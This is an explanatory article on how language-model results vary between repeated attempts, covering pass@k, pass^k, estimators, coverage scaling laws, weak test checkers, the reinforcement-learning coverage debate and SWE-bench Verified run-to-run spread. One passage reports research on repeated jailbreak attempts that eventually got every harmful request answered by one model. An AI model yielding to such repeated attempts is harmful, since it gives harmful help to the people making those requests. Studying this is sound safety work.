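# Variation between repeated attempts by language models: typical attempts, best attempts and what evaluations should report

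## Attempts, success rates and the measures used for them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers test what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as answering a question, repairing a software fault or changing a customer's flight booking. The same model can get different results on the same task, for example repairing a fault on its first try and failing to on its second. The size of these differences matters when interpreting almost any published score, because a score usually rests on very few tries. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) observes that most papers on models that use tools report a figure from a single try at each task.

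Repeated attempts differ partly because a language model's text is drawn at random, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this draw as the reason ChatGPT answers the same question in different ways. The model reads each drawn token before producing the next, so a small early difference can grow into a different argument or program. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, repeated attempts are not identical in practice.

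An attempt is one try at one task, with nothing carried over from earlier tries. For a plain question, that means one answer. An agent is a language model together with its harness, the program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and when it stops, and a single attempt by an agent may run to hundreds of steps. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model repair real software, with each attempt made independently, and counted the whole back-and-forth between model and tools as one attempt. They call an attempt a "sample". Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls it a "trial", and papers on training tend to call it a "rollout".

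A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a benchmark run is one attempt at every task, which gives one overall score. A run over 500 tasks contains 500 attempts but only one at each task, so it does not show how the agent would have done on a second attempt at any of them.

### Pass-or-fail tasks and scores on a scale

Many tasks have only two outcomes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark built at OpenAI with 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a handful of automatic tests. An attempt passes if the program passes all the tests and fails otherwise.

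One number describes an agent's performance on a task like this: the task success rate, p, which is the probability that a single attempt solves the task. Success rates can vary widely within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which their model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One attempt at each would most likely produce one pass and two failures, and would not reveal that the second problem takes about six attempts on average to solve while the third takes 200.

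Other tasks give a score on a continuous scale, such as the running time of a program or the accuracy of a machine-learning model that the agent has trained. For these tasks, the evaluator needs the distribution of scores rather than a single probability. The median is the score with half of the attempts below it and half above. The 90th percentile, or 0.9 quantile, is the score that 90% of attempts fall at or below.

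Suppose an agent trains a model ten times, and the resulting accuracies, in percent, are 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 67, 72 and 85. The median is 62, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. The mean is 63.7, higher than the median because the 85 raises it. An evaluator can turn these scores into passes and failures by setting a threshold, but the success rate then depends heavily on the threshold. Seven of the ten attempts reach 60, and only two reach 70.

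### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise pass-or-fail results over a benchmark. Pass@1 is the average success rate across tasks. Pass@k, which Brown and colleagues call coverage, is the expected share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the expected share of tasks that all k attempts solve.

If attempts are independent, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k all follow from the success rates on each task. An agent with success rate p fails k times in a row with probability (1−p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1−p)^k. It succeeds every time with probability p^k. Averaging these last two probabilities over the tasks gives pass@k and pass^k, which both equal pass@1 when k = 1. On the hardest of the three Codex problems, with p = 0.005, a hundred attempts would produce at least one correct program 39% of the time.

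Which measure matters depends on what happens to the failures. Pass@k suits a programmer with a good set of tests, who can throw away ninety-nine bad programs and keep the one that works. A customer who wants a refund gets only one conversation, so the agent needs to succeed consistently. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the agent has to follow a company's rules, introduced pass^k to measure the chance that all k attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts.

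The older measure comes from program synthesis. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ and reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs that its system got right within B trials. Each trial compiled a candidate and ran it on test cases. The best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with about a quarter for the single most likely translation. The system tried candidates in order of probability and could use a compiler error to choose the next one, so the trials were not independent attempts. Chen and colleagues credited the measure to Kulal's group under the name pass@k, applied it to independent samples and introduced the estimator that is now standard. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

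Comparing pass@k across values of k requires care, because the best sampling temperature can change with k. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that, for one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred attempts are more useful when they differ from one another. A success rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model and the harness.

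### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator makes n attempts at a task and counts c successes. The simplest way to get pass@k would be to make exactly k attempts and check whether any succeeded. That is right on average but very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made more attempts than they needed, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100, and used

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

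averaged over the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success.

Suppose a model makes n = 10 attempts, c = 2 of them succeed, and we want the chance of at least one success in k = 5 attempts. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them include only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

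A simpler estimate puts the observed success rate straight into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With the same numbers, this "plug-in" estimate is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Chen and colleagues explain that it is lower because it amounts to drawing five results from the pool of ten with replacement, so the same failure can turn up several times in one group. They found that it consistently underestimates pass@k, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

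The plug-in estimate of 67% can be closer to the truth than the standard estimate of 78%. If the agent's real success rate is 20%, its real pass@5 is 67%, and the plug-in is exactly right in this case. But ten attempts with such an agent produce exactly two successes only about 30% of the time. Over many sets of ten attempts, the standard estimate would average 67% and the plug-in 59%. The plug-in is too low on average because pass@5 rises more slowly at higher success rates, so an unlucky count lowers the plug-in by more than an equally lucky count raises it.

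Yao and colleagues give the matching estimate for pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that consist entirely of successes. The plug-in estimate is biased in the opposite direction here, so it tends to make an agent look more consistent than it is. With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 5, the standard estimate is 22% and the plug-in estimate is 33%.

Both standard estimators need at least k attempts per task. When k exceeds the number of attempts per task, n, an evaluator has to assume something about how success rates are spread over the tasks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit mixtures of Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, to the success counts from all tasks at once. They tested the method on recorded results with 80 attempts per task, using only five of them to estimate measures at k = 60. On 30 competition-mathematics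 tasks, the plug-in estimates differed from the 80-attempt reference by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 for the fitted curves. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the differences were 13.7 and 1.4 points. This large gain depends on attempts being independent, and Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct estimators whenever n is at least k.

### Best-of-k and the upper percentiles

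Best-of-k means making k attempts and keeping the one that a stated selection rule ranks highest. The rule can be a test, vote, judge or score, and it chooses without knowledge of the true result. If the rule ranks attempts perfectly, best-of-k on a pass-or-fail task equals pass@k, but real rules do worse. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, generated 100 programs for each HumanEval problem. Choosing among them with the benchmark's own tests solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the program with the highest average token probability solved 44.5%. Generating a single program per problem solved 37.7%.

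With perfect selection on a continuous scale, best-of-k is the highest of k scores. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an estimator for its expected value that is much like the one for pass@k. The estimator sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and weights the i-th by C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k), the chance that it is the highest in a random group of k. For the ten accuracies above and k = 3, the 85 gets a weight of 36/120, the 72 gets 28/120, and so on down to 1/120 for the 58. The expected best of three is 72.3, against a mean of 63.7 for a single attempt. For k = 10, the estimate depends entirely on the one attempt that scored 85.

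For any distribution of scores, let F(x) be the probability that one attempt scores x or less. The best of k attempts scores x or less only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^k if the attempts are independent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of how companies choose which model variants to publish scores for, uses this fact to prove that the expected maximum of several draws is higher than the expected value of a single draw whenever the draws vary.

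The median best-of-k result is the score x at which F(x)^k = 0.5, where F(x) is the share of single attempts that score x or lower. This gives F(x) = 0.5^(1/k). For k = 3 this is 0.79, so the typical best of three attempts is at about the 79th percentile of single attempts. For k = 10 it is at the 93rd percentile, which about one single attempt in fifteen exceeds, and for k = 20 it is at the 97th.

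The gain in points depends on the spread of the scores. If every attempt scores within a point of every other, best-of-20 gains less than a point. If a few attempts do far better than the rest, as in the invented example, it can gain many points. Readers cannot tell which percentile a best score represents unless they know the number of attempts.

### Two agents with the same average

Two hypothetical agents attempt a benchmark of pass-or-fail tasks. Agent A has a 50% success rate on every task. Agent B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half.

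| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 50% on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Agent B: 100% on half, 0% on half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A's five attempts all fail with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%, and all succeed with the same probability, which gives its row. Extra attempts don't change agent B's results. Although both agents average 50%, someone who can check results and retry should much prefer A, while someone who needs the same task done correctly every day should prefer B, once they know which half of the tasks it can do.

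Agents A and B differ in where their variation lies. Within-task variation is the difference between attempts by the same agent at the same task, and between-task variation is the difference in success rate from one task to another. Tironi and colleagues build their model on this separation, which has an exact form for pass-or-fail results. If p is an agent's success rate on a task and m is the average of p over the tasks, the total variance is m(1−m). This equals the average of p(1−p) over the tasks, which is the within-task part, plus the variance of p between tasks. Both agents have a total variance of 0.25, all of it within tasks for A and between tasks for B.

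One benchmark run cannot show the split, because either agent would pass about half of the tasks. A second run begins to show it, since agent B would repeat its first results exactly, while agent A would get the same result as before on about half of the tasks. Pass^2 equals m² plus the between-task variance, which is 25% for A and 50% for B.

Anthropic's guide gives a common description of the two measures, in which pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by the tenth attempt. For the same reason, this description fits agent A but not agent B at all, although the guide does note that each task has its own success rate.

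Real agents fall somewhere in between. Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% on their 115 retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had a success rate of 61%, and 61% if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others. So this agent solved a good number of tasks nearly every time, while its success on many others was partly luck. Some of the variation came from a second language model, which played the customer and worded its requests differently in each conversation.

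## The 2024 study of thousands of samples per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (July 2024) measured how coverage grows when a model makes up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, had already kept improving with up to a million samples per problem. Brown and colleagues used five benchmarks to test whether this gain extended to other tasks and models.

| Benchmark | Problems used | What counts as a success | Attempts per problem |
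|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school arithmetic in words | 128 | correct final answer | 10,000 |
| MATH: harder mathematics | 128 | correct final answer | 10,000 |
| MiniF2F-MATH: formal proofs | 130 | a proof checker accepts the proof | 10,000 |
| CodeContests: contest programming | 140 | the program passes hidden tests | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite: faults in real software | 300 | the repaired software passes its tests | 250 |

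Brown's group ran two of Meta's open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on the first four benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite needs an agent, so the group paired DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with the open-source harness Moatless Tools and limited it to 250 attempts per problem to save money. Every attempt at a problem used the same prompt and settings.

Coverage rose on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and made one attempt per fault. This comparison shows what a weaker model can do with many more tries, but it is little help in judging which system was better at equal effort. A fairer comparison used the same harness for all the models and included the cost. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of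 the faults for about $11 in total, while single attempts solved 24.0% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51.

The sampling temperature for SWE-bench Lite was 1.6, which is high. The best temperature for a single attempt is often lower than the best for many attempts, so a lower temperature might have raised the single-attempt score of 15.9%.

Some of the steepest gains came from very small models. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1%, or ten of the 140 problems, with 10,000. Its average success rate on those ten was therefore about 0.3% per attempt, and it failed all 10,000 attempts at each of the other 130. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included less code.

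### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted most of their curves:

coverage ≈ exp(−c·k^(−r)),

where k is the number of attempts and c and r are positive constants fitted separately to each model and benchmark. When coverage is close to 100%, this means that the share of problems still unsolved is about c·k^(−r), a power law. Ten times as many attempts divide the unsolved share by 10^r, however many attempts came before. The fit was poor for some curves, most obviously on the formal proofs.

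The power law is puzzling at first because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially. It equals (1−p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt and k is the number of attempts. With p = 10%, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how these exponential curves can average out to a much slower power law. This happens because success rates vary across problems, and it depends in particular on how many problems have success rates close to zero.

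A Beta distribution shows how this works. Suppose the success rates on a benchmark follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has density

p^(a−1)·(1−p)^(b−1) / B(a, b).

The beta function B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. It equals Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a+b), where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. To get the share of problems unsolved after k attempts, we average (1−p)^k over this density. Multiplying by (1−p)^k just raises the exponent of (1−p) from b−1 to b+k−1, so the integral is another beta function:

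mean of (1−p)^k = B(a, b+k) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b+k)/Γ(a+b+k)].

The first bracket does not depend on k, and the second is approximately k^(−a) for large k. The unsolved share therefore falls as k^(−a), where a controls how heavily success rates are concentrated near zero.

If a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the average success rate is 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5), or 5%. The table compares this benchmark with one on which every problem has a success rate of exactly 5%.

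| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every success rate is 5% | Unsolved if success rates follow Beta(0.5, 9.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 3.0% |

The benchmarks have the same pass@1 but need very different numbers of attempts to reach high coverage. In the last column, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 cuts the unsolved share by a factor of nearly ten, close to the √100 = 10 that the power law predicts. The problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. Under this distribution, a third of the problems have success rates below 1 in 100, and 3.4% below 1 in 10,000.

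Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a density of success rates proportional to p^(a−1) near zero is enough to produce the power law, even if the full distribution is not exactly Beta, and that, under mild conditions, the power law cannot arise without it. They checked this account against the Pythia models' attempts at MATH and against repeated attempts to jailbreak other models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests they normally refuse. In most cases, the success rates had the predicted tail near zero. Llama 3 8B did not have this tail because each of the 159 harmful requests worked on it within the allowed number of attempts, so its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

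Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already fitted a Beta model to the 2024 curves and found that the exponent a was typically about 0.35. At that value, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts. A different model, in which successive attempts at a problem are correlated and so add less and less, also fit well. A coverage curve alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but since Brown's group generated every attempt independently, it is more natural to explain the curves by differences in success rate between problems.

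Evaluators can therefore predict coverage by fitting the distribution of success rates, as Tironi's group did, instead of extending the coverage curve. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a known exponent and found that it reduced the relative error in the estimated exponent about tenfold.

### Finding the correct attempt

High coverage helps a user only if they can pick out a correct attempt. GSM8K and MATH have no automatic checker that works without the answer key, so Brown and colleagues tried three selection rules on the samples from the two Llama models. The first, majority voting, picks the most common final answer. The second uses a reward model, a separate model trained to score the quality of responses, and picks the answer from the highest-scoring response. The third adds up the reward model's scores for each distinct answer and picks the answer with the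 largest total.

All three rules leveled off at around 100 samples, though the paper's abstract puts the limit at several hundred. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but the share of problems for which the best rule selected a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The accuracy of majority voting must level off as the number of attempts grows, because voting ends up solving exactly those problems on which the correct answer is the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem in 20% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%. The correct answer may win a vote among five attempts by luck, but the wrong answer will win almost every vote among 10,000. A reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct attempt, but every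 additional wrong attempt is another chance for it to give a mistake the top score.

A reliable checker tests each answer separately, so it can identify a correct one however many wrong answers there are. A proof checker for Lean, the formal language used in MiniF2F, accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, so the user can generate proofs until one passes. This takes 1/p attempts on average, and every gain in coverage is then a gain in solved problems. Thorough software tests can do the same. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, the benchmark's own tests both identified the successful repairs and produced the score, so the 56% is what a developer could get with tests as good as the benchmark's. With weaker tests, the developer would also accept some bad repairs.

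### Weak checkers and guessable answers

Brown and colleagues found faults in the tests used to check attempts in their 2024 study. For 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could pass a repair on one run and fail it on another. The researchers ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result, and the coverage curve looked similar when they left the 34 problems out. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. On these problems, a model may need several correct attempts before one matches the exact output that the tests expect.

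Wrong programs that pass are a greater danger, because more attempts produce more of them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in programs that models wrote for HumanEval and for MBPP, a similar set of simple Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger hidden set of tests to check which of those programs were correct.

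More attempts cannot raise the accuracy of resampling above a fixed limit. If 20% of a model's programs for a task are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests and the rest fail, then the first program to pass is correct with probability 20/25, or 80%. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but the probability that it is correct stays at 80%. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had lower limits because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a stronger one. This effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

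They also gave each accepted program a value of 1 if it was correct and a penalty if it was wrong. Even with free computation, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten, because easy tasks are settled early. If a model has a 50% success rate on one task and 0.1% on another, and 1% of its programs for each are wrong but pass, the first task will usually be settled within a few attempts. Later attempts will go almost entirely to the second task, where ten out of eleven passing programs are wrong.

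In mathematics, the checker compares only the final answer, which a model can guess. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a baseline that lists the most common answers from the training set without attempting the problem. The baseline beat repeated sampling from some models on mathematical and factual questions. Honovich and Levy (2025), summarising the same work, report that listing common answers matches or beats sampling on MATH and the factual dataset Entity Questions, with far fewer attempts.

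Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH is therefore weak evidence of mathematical ability. The evidence for the larger models is better. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and judged more than 90% of it valid. However, guessing matters most on problems with success rates of 10% or less, and only five of the GSM8K problems had rates that low. One of those five had a wrong answer in the key. They did not do the same check on MATH.

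### Does reinforcement learning raise coverage?

Repeated sampling became central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model solve problems that the original "base" model could not, or just makes it solve the same ones more reliably. In this method of training models to reason, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. This greatly raises pass@1.

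Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. The clearest figures come from Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on 2,000 competition problems, with another 821 held back for testing.

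| | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, pass@1 almost tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Success rates on another benchmark, Minerva, show how both can happen. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low rates such as 10% or 20%, and more had no successes. Training had moved variation from within tasks to between tasks, which raises the average but makes extra attempts less useful.

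*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two smaller models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't greatly increase coverage is stronger than the evidence that it reduces coverage. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, the model trained with Reinforce++ scored about half a point higher than the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole coverage curve.

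The main objection is that base models reach many of their correct answers by bad reasoning. AIME, an American mathematics competition used throughout this dispute, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would find the correct answer to 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the ordinary pass@k curves of Qwen2.5-32B and its trained version converged, but on the new measure the trained version stayed well ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

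These results depend on an 8-billion-parameter model that graded the reasoning in each attempt several times. Wen and colleagues checked only some of its grades by hand. They also required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, which may penalise a base model that skips steps. Their proof shows that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more common, provided that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than bad reasoning does. The proof is less of a challenge to Yue's result because it assumes that some attempts at the training problem already succeed, so it could hold even if the trained model never solves anything new.

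Other checks suggest that guessing is only part of the explanation. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read the base model's reasoning on the hardest remaining ones it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five out of six. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers inspected manually. The base models caught up on programming problems too, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

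*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) takes the guessing objection further and replaces pass@k with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. Random guessing scores poorly once τ is more than a few percent. But Cover@τ also excludes the rare, valid solutions that Brown's group set out to find, so it measures reliability but doesn't show whether training makes new problems solvable.

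A later paper, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), tracked individual problems. Throughout training, it retested problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, which hid the gain in the overall pass@256. Some of this change would happen without any training, because a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of no successes in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of at least one in the next 256.

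A second experiment in the same work avoids this difficulty. Training problems were grouped by how many of eight attempts succeeded, and training was restricted to one group at a time. Training only on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase coverage, and that the choice of training problems affects whether it does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model. However, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce and leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors mostly unchanged.

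Because the curves cross, a ranking of models can depend on k, whichever side is right about new abilities. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), whose experiments included 1.15 million responses to 3,600 questions, reports that rankings changed with the number of samples, the benchmark and the grading rules. It recommends comparing complete systems, including their rules for selecting the final answer and deciding when to stop sampling.

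## Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Brown's group made thousands of attempts per problem to see how much a model could eventually solve. More commonly, a researcher runs an agent once on a standard benchmark and publishes the score. In February 2026, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus studied how different that score could have been.

The 60,000 attempts came from three models: Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model; DeepSWE-preview, a coding model trained with reinforcement learning; and Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model worked in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at both temperature zero and the temperature its developers recommend. Each of the twelve resulting configurations ran the 500-task benchmark ten times.

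Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and an attempt succeeds if the repaired code passes tests that the agent never sees. The benchmark is now a poor way to rank the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks, and signs that leading models saw some of the solutions in training. But these problems are the same in every run, so they can't explain why one agent's score changes between runs. A test that rejects every correct repair reduces the variation, because every attempt at that task fails.

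### How much single runs differed

The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B on nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
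| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the twelve configurations. Six points is 30 tasks. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide to what one more run might score. The standard deviation was above 1 point in nine of the configurations.

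Scores were no more stable at temperature zero. The standard deviations average 1.2 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.5 at zero. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so this difference is not good evidence that temperature zero makes scores less stable. DeepSWE-preview also scored lower at temperature zero, by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

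Devstral-2 scored almost 30 points higher with the nano-agent harness than with R2E-Gym, so the choice of harness mattered far more than chance variation between runs. With R2E-Gym, its average was only half a point above DeepSWE-preview's. Even if those two averages were exactly right, DeepSWE-preview would score higher in a single run of each model about two times in five.

### Mixed results on the same task

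A standard deviation of 1 or 2 points hides much larger changes on individual tasks. Two agents, both at their recommended temperatures, show this:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The last column, pass@5 minus pass^5, is the share of tasks on which five attempts would include at least one success and at least one failure. For DeepSWE-preview, this is about 187 of the 500 tasks, more than it solves in an average run.

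The total score moves much less because good luck on some tasks mostly cancels bad luck on others. To check whether this accounts for the spread between runs, let q = p(1−p) be the variance of a single attempt at a task with success rate p. The chance of mixed results in five attempts is 1 − p^5 − (1−p)^5 = 5q(1−q). Since q is at most 0.25, the average q must be between 0.20 and 0.27 times the share of tasks with mixed results. If attempts are independent, this gives a standard deviation between runs of 1.2 to 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview and 1.0 to 1.2 for Devstral-2. The observed values were 1.5 and 1.1, so independent luck on each task is enough to explain them.

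How consistently a model solves tasks seems to depend on the combination of model and harness. Bjarnason and colleagues take Devstral-2's narrower gaps as a sign that stronger models are more consistent. But on R2E-Gym at temperature zero, the same model gained 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, the largest gain in their study, which makes that interpretation doubtful.

An older result shows that a small spread between runs can hide large variation on individual tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with scores between 17.33% and 18.67% and a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Yet pass@1 was 17.94% and pass@6 was 32.67%, so many tasks were solved in some runs but not in others.

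The standard deviation of 0.49 points is probably too low. Pass@2 minus pass@1 equals the average of p(1−p), where p is the chance of solving a given task in one attempt. Pass@2 was 23.89%, so that average is about 0.06. For 300 independent attempts, this implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and six runs would be this close together only about one time in fifty.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends estimating this kind of noise from the results on each question instead of from the total score of each run. In a simulation of five runs over 100 questions, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions. Evaluators who have already made several runs can calculate the better estimate without running the model again.

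### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so two attempts can differ only if the calculated probabilities differ. They can differ because computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model computes each probability from very long sums, so small differences of this kind can arise in many places.

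Thinking Machines found that the order of additions changes mainly because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. A popular explanation was that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same answer every time, even on a highly parallel processor. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in.

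Rounding differences are tiny, so most have no effect on the output, but they can change it when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two attempts at the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word.

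Researchers ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's answers diverged on more than 90% of 500 mathematics problems. With a more precise 32-bit format, which needs roughly twice the memory and time, they diverged on 2.2%.

Different text often leads to the same answer. On those 500 problems in BF16, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points across the 12 setups. If chance affects each problem independently, the model would solve a problem in one of two setups but not the other only about a tenth of the time. The same model's standard deviation was 9.15 points on AIME 2024, which is fewer than three of that test's 30 problems.

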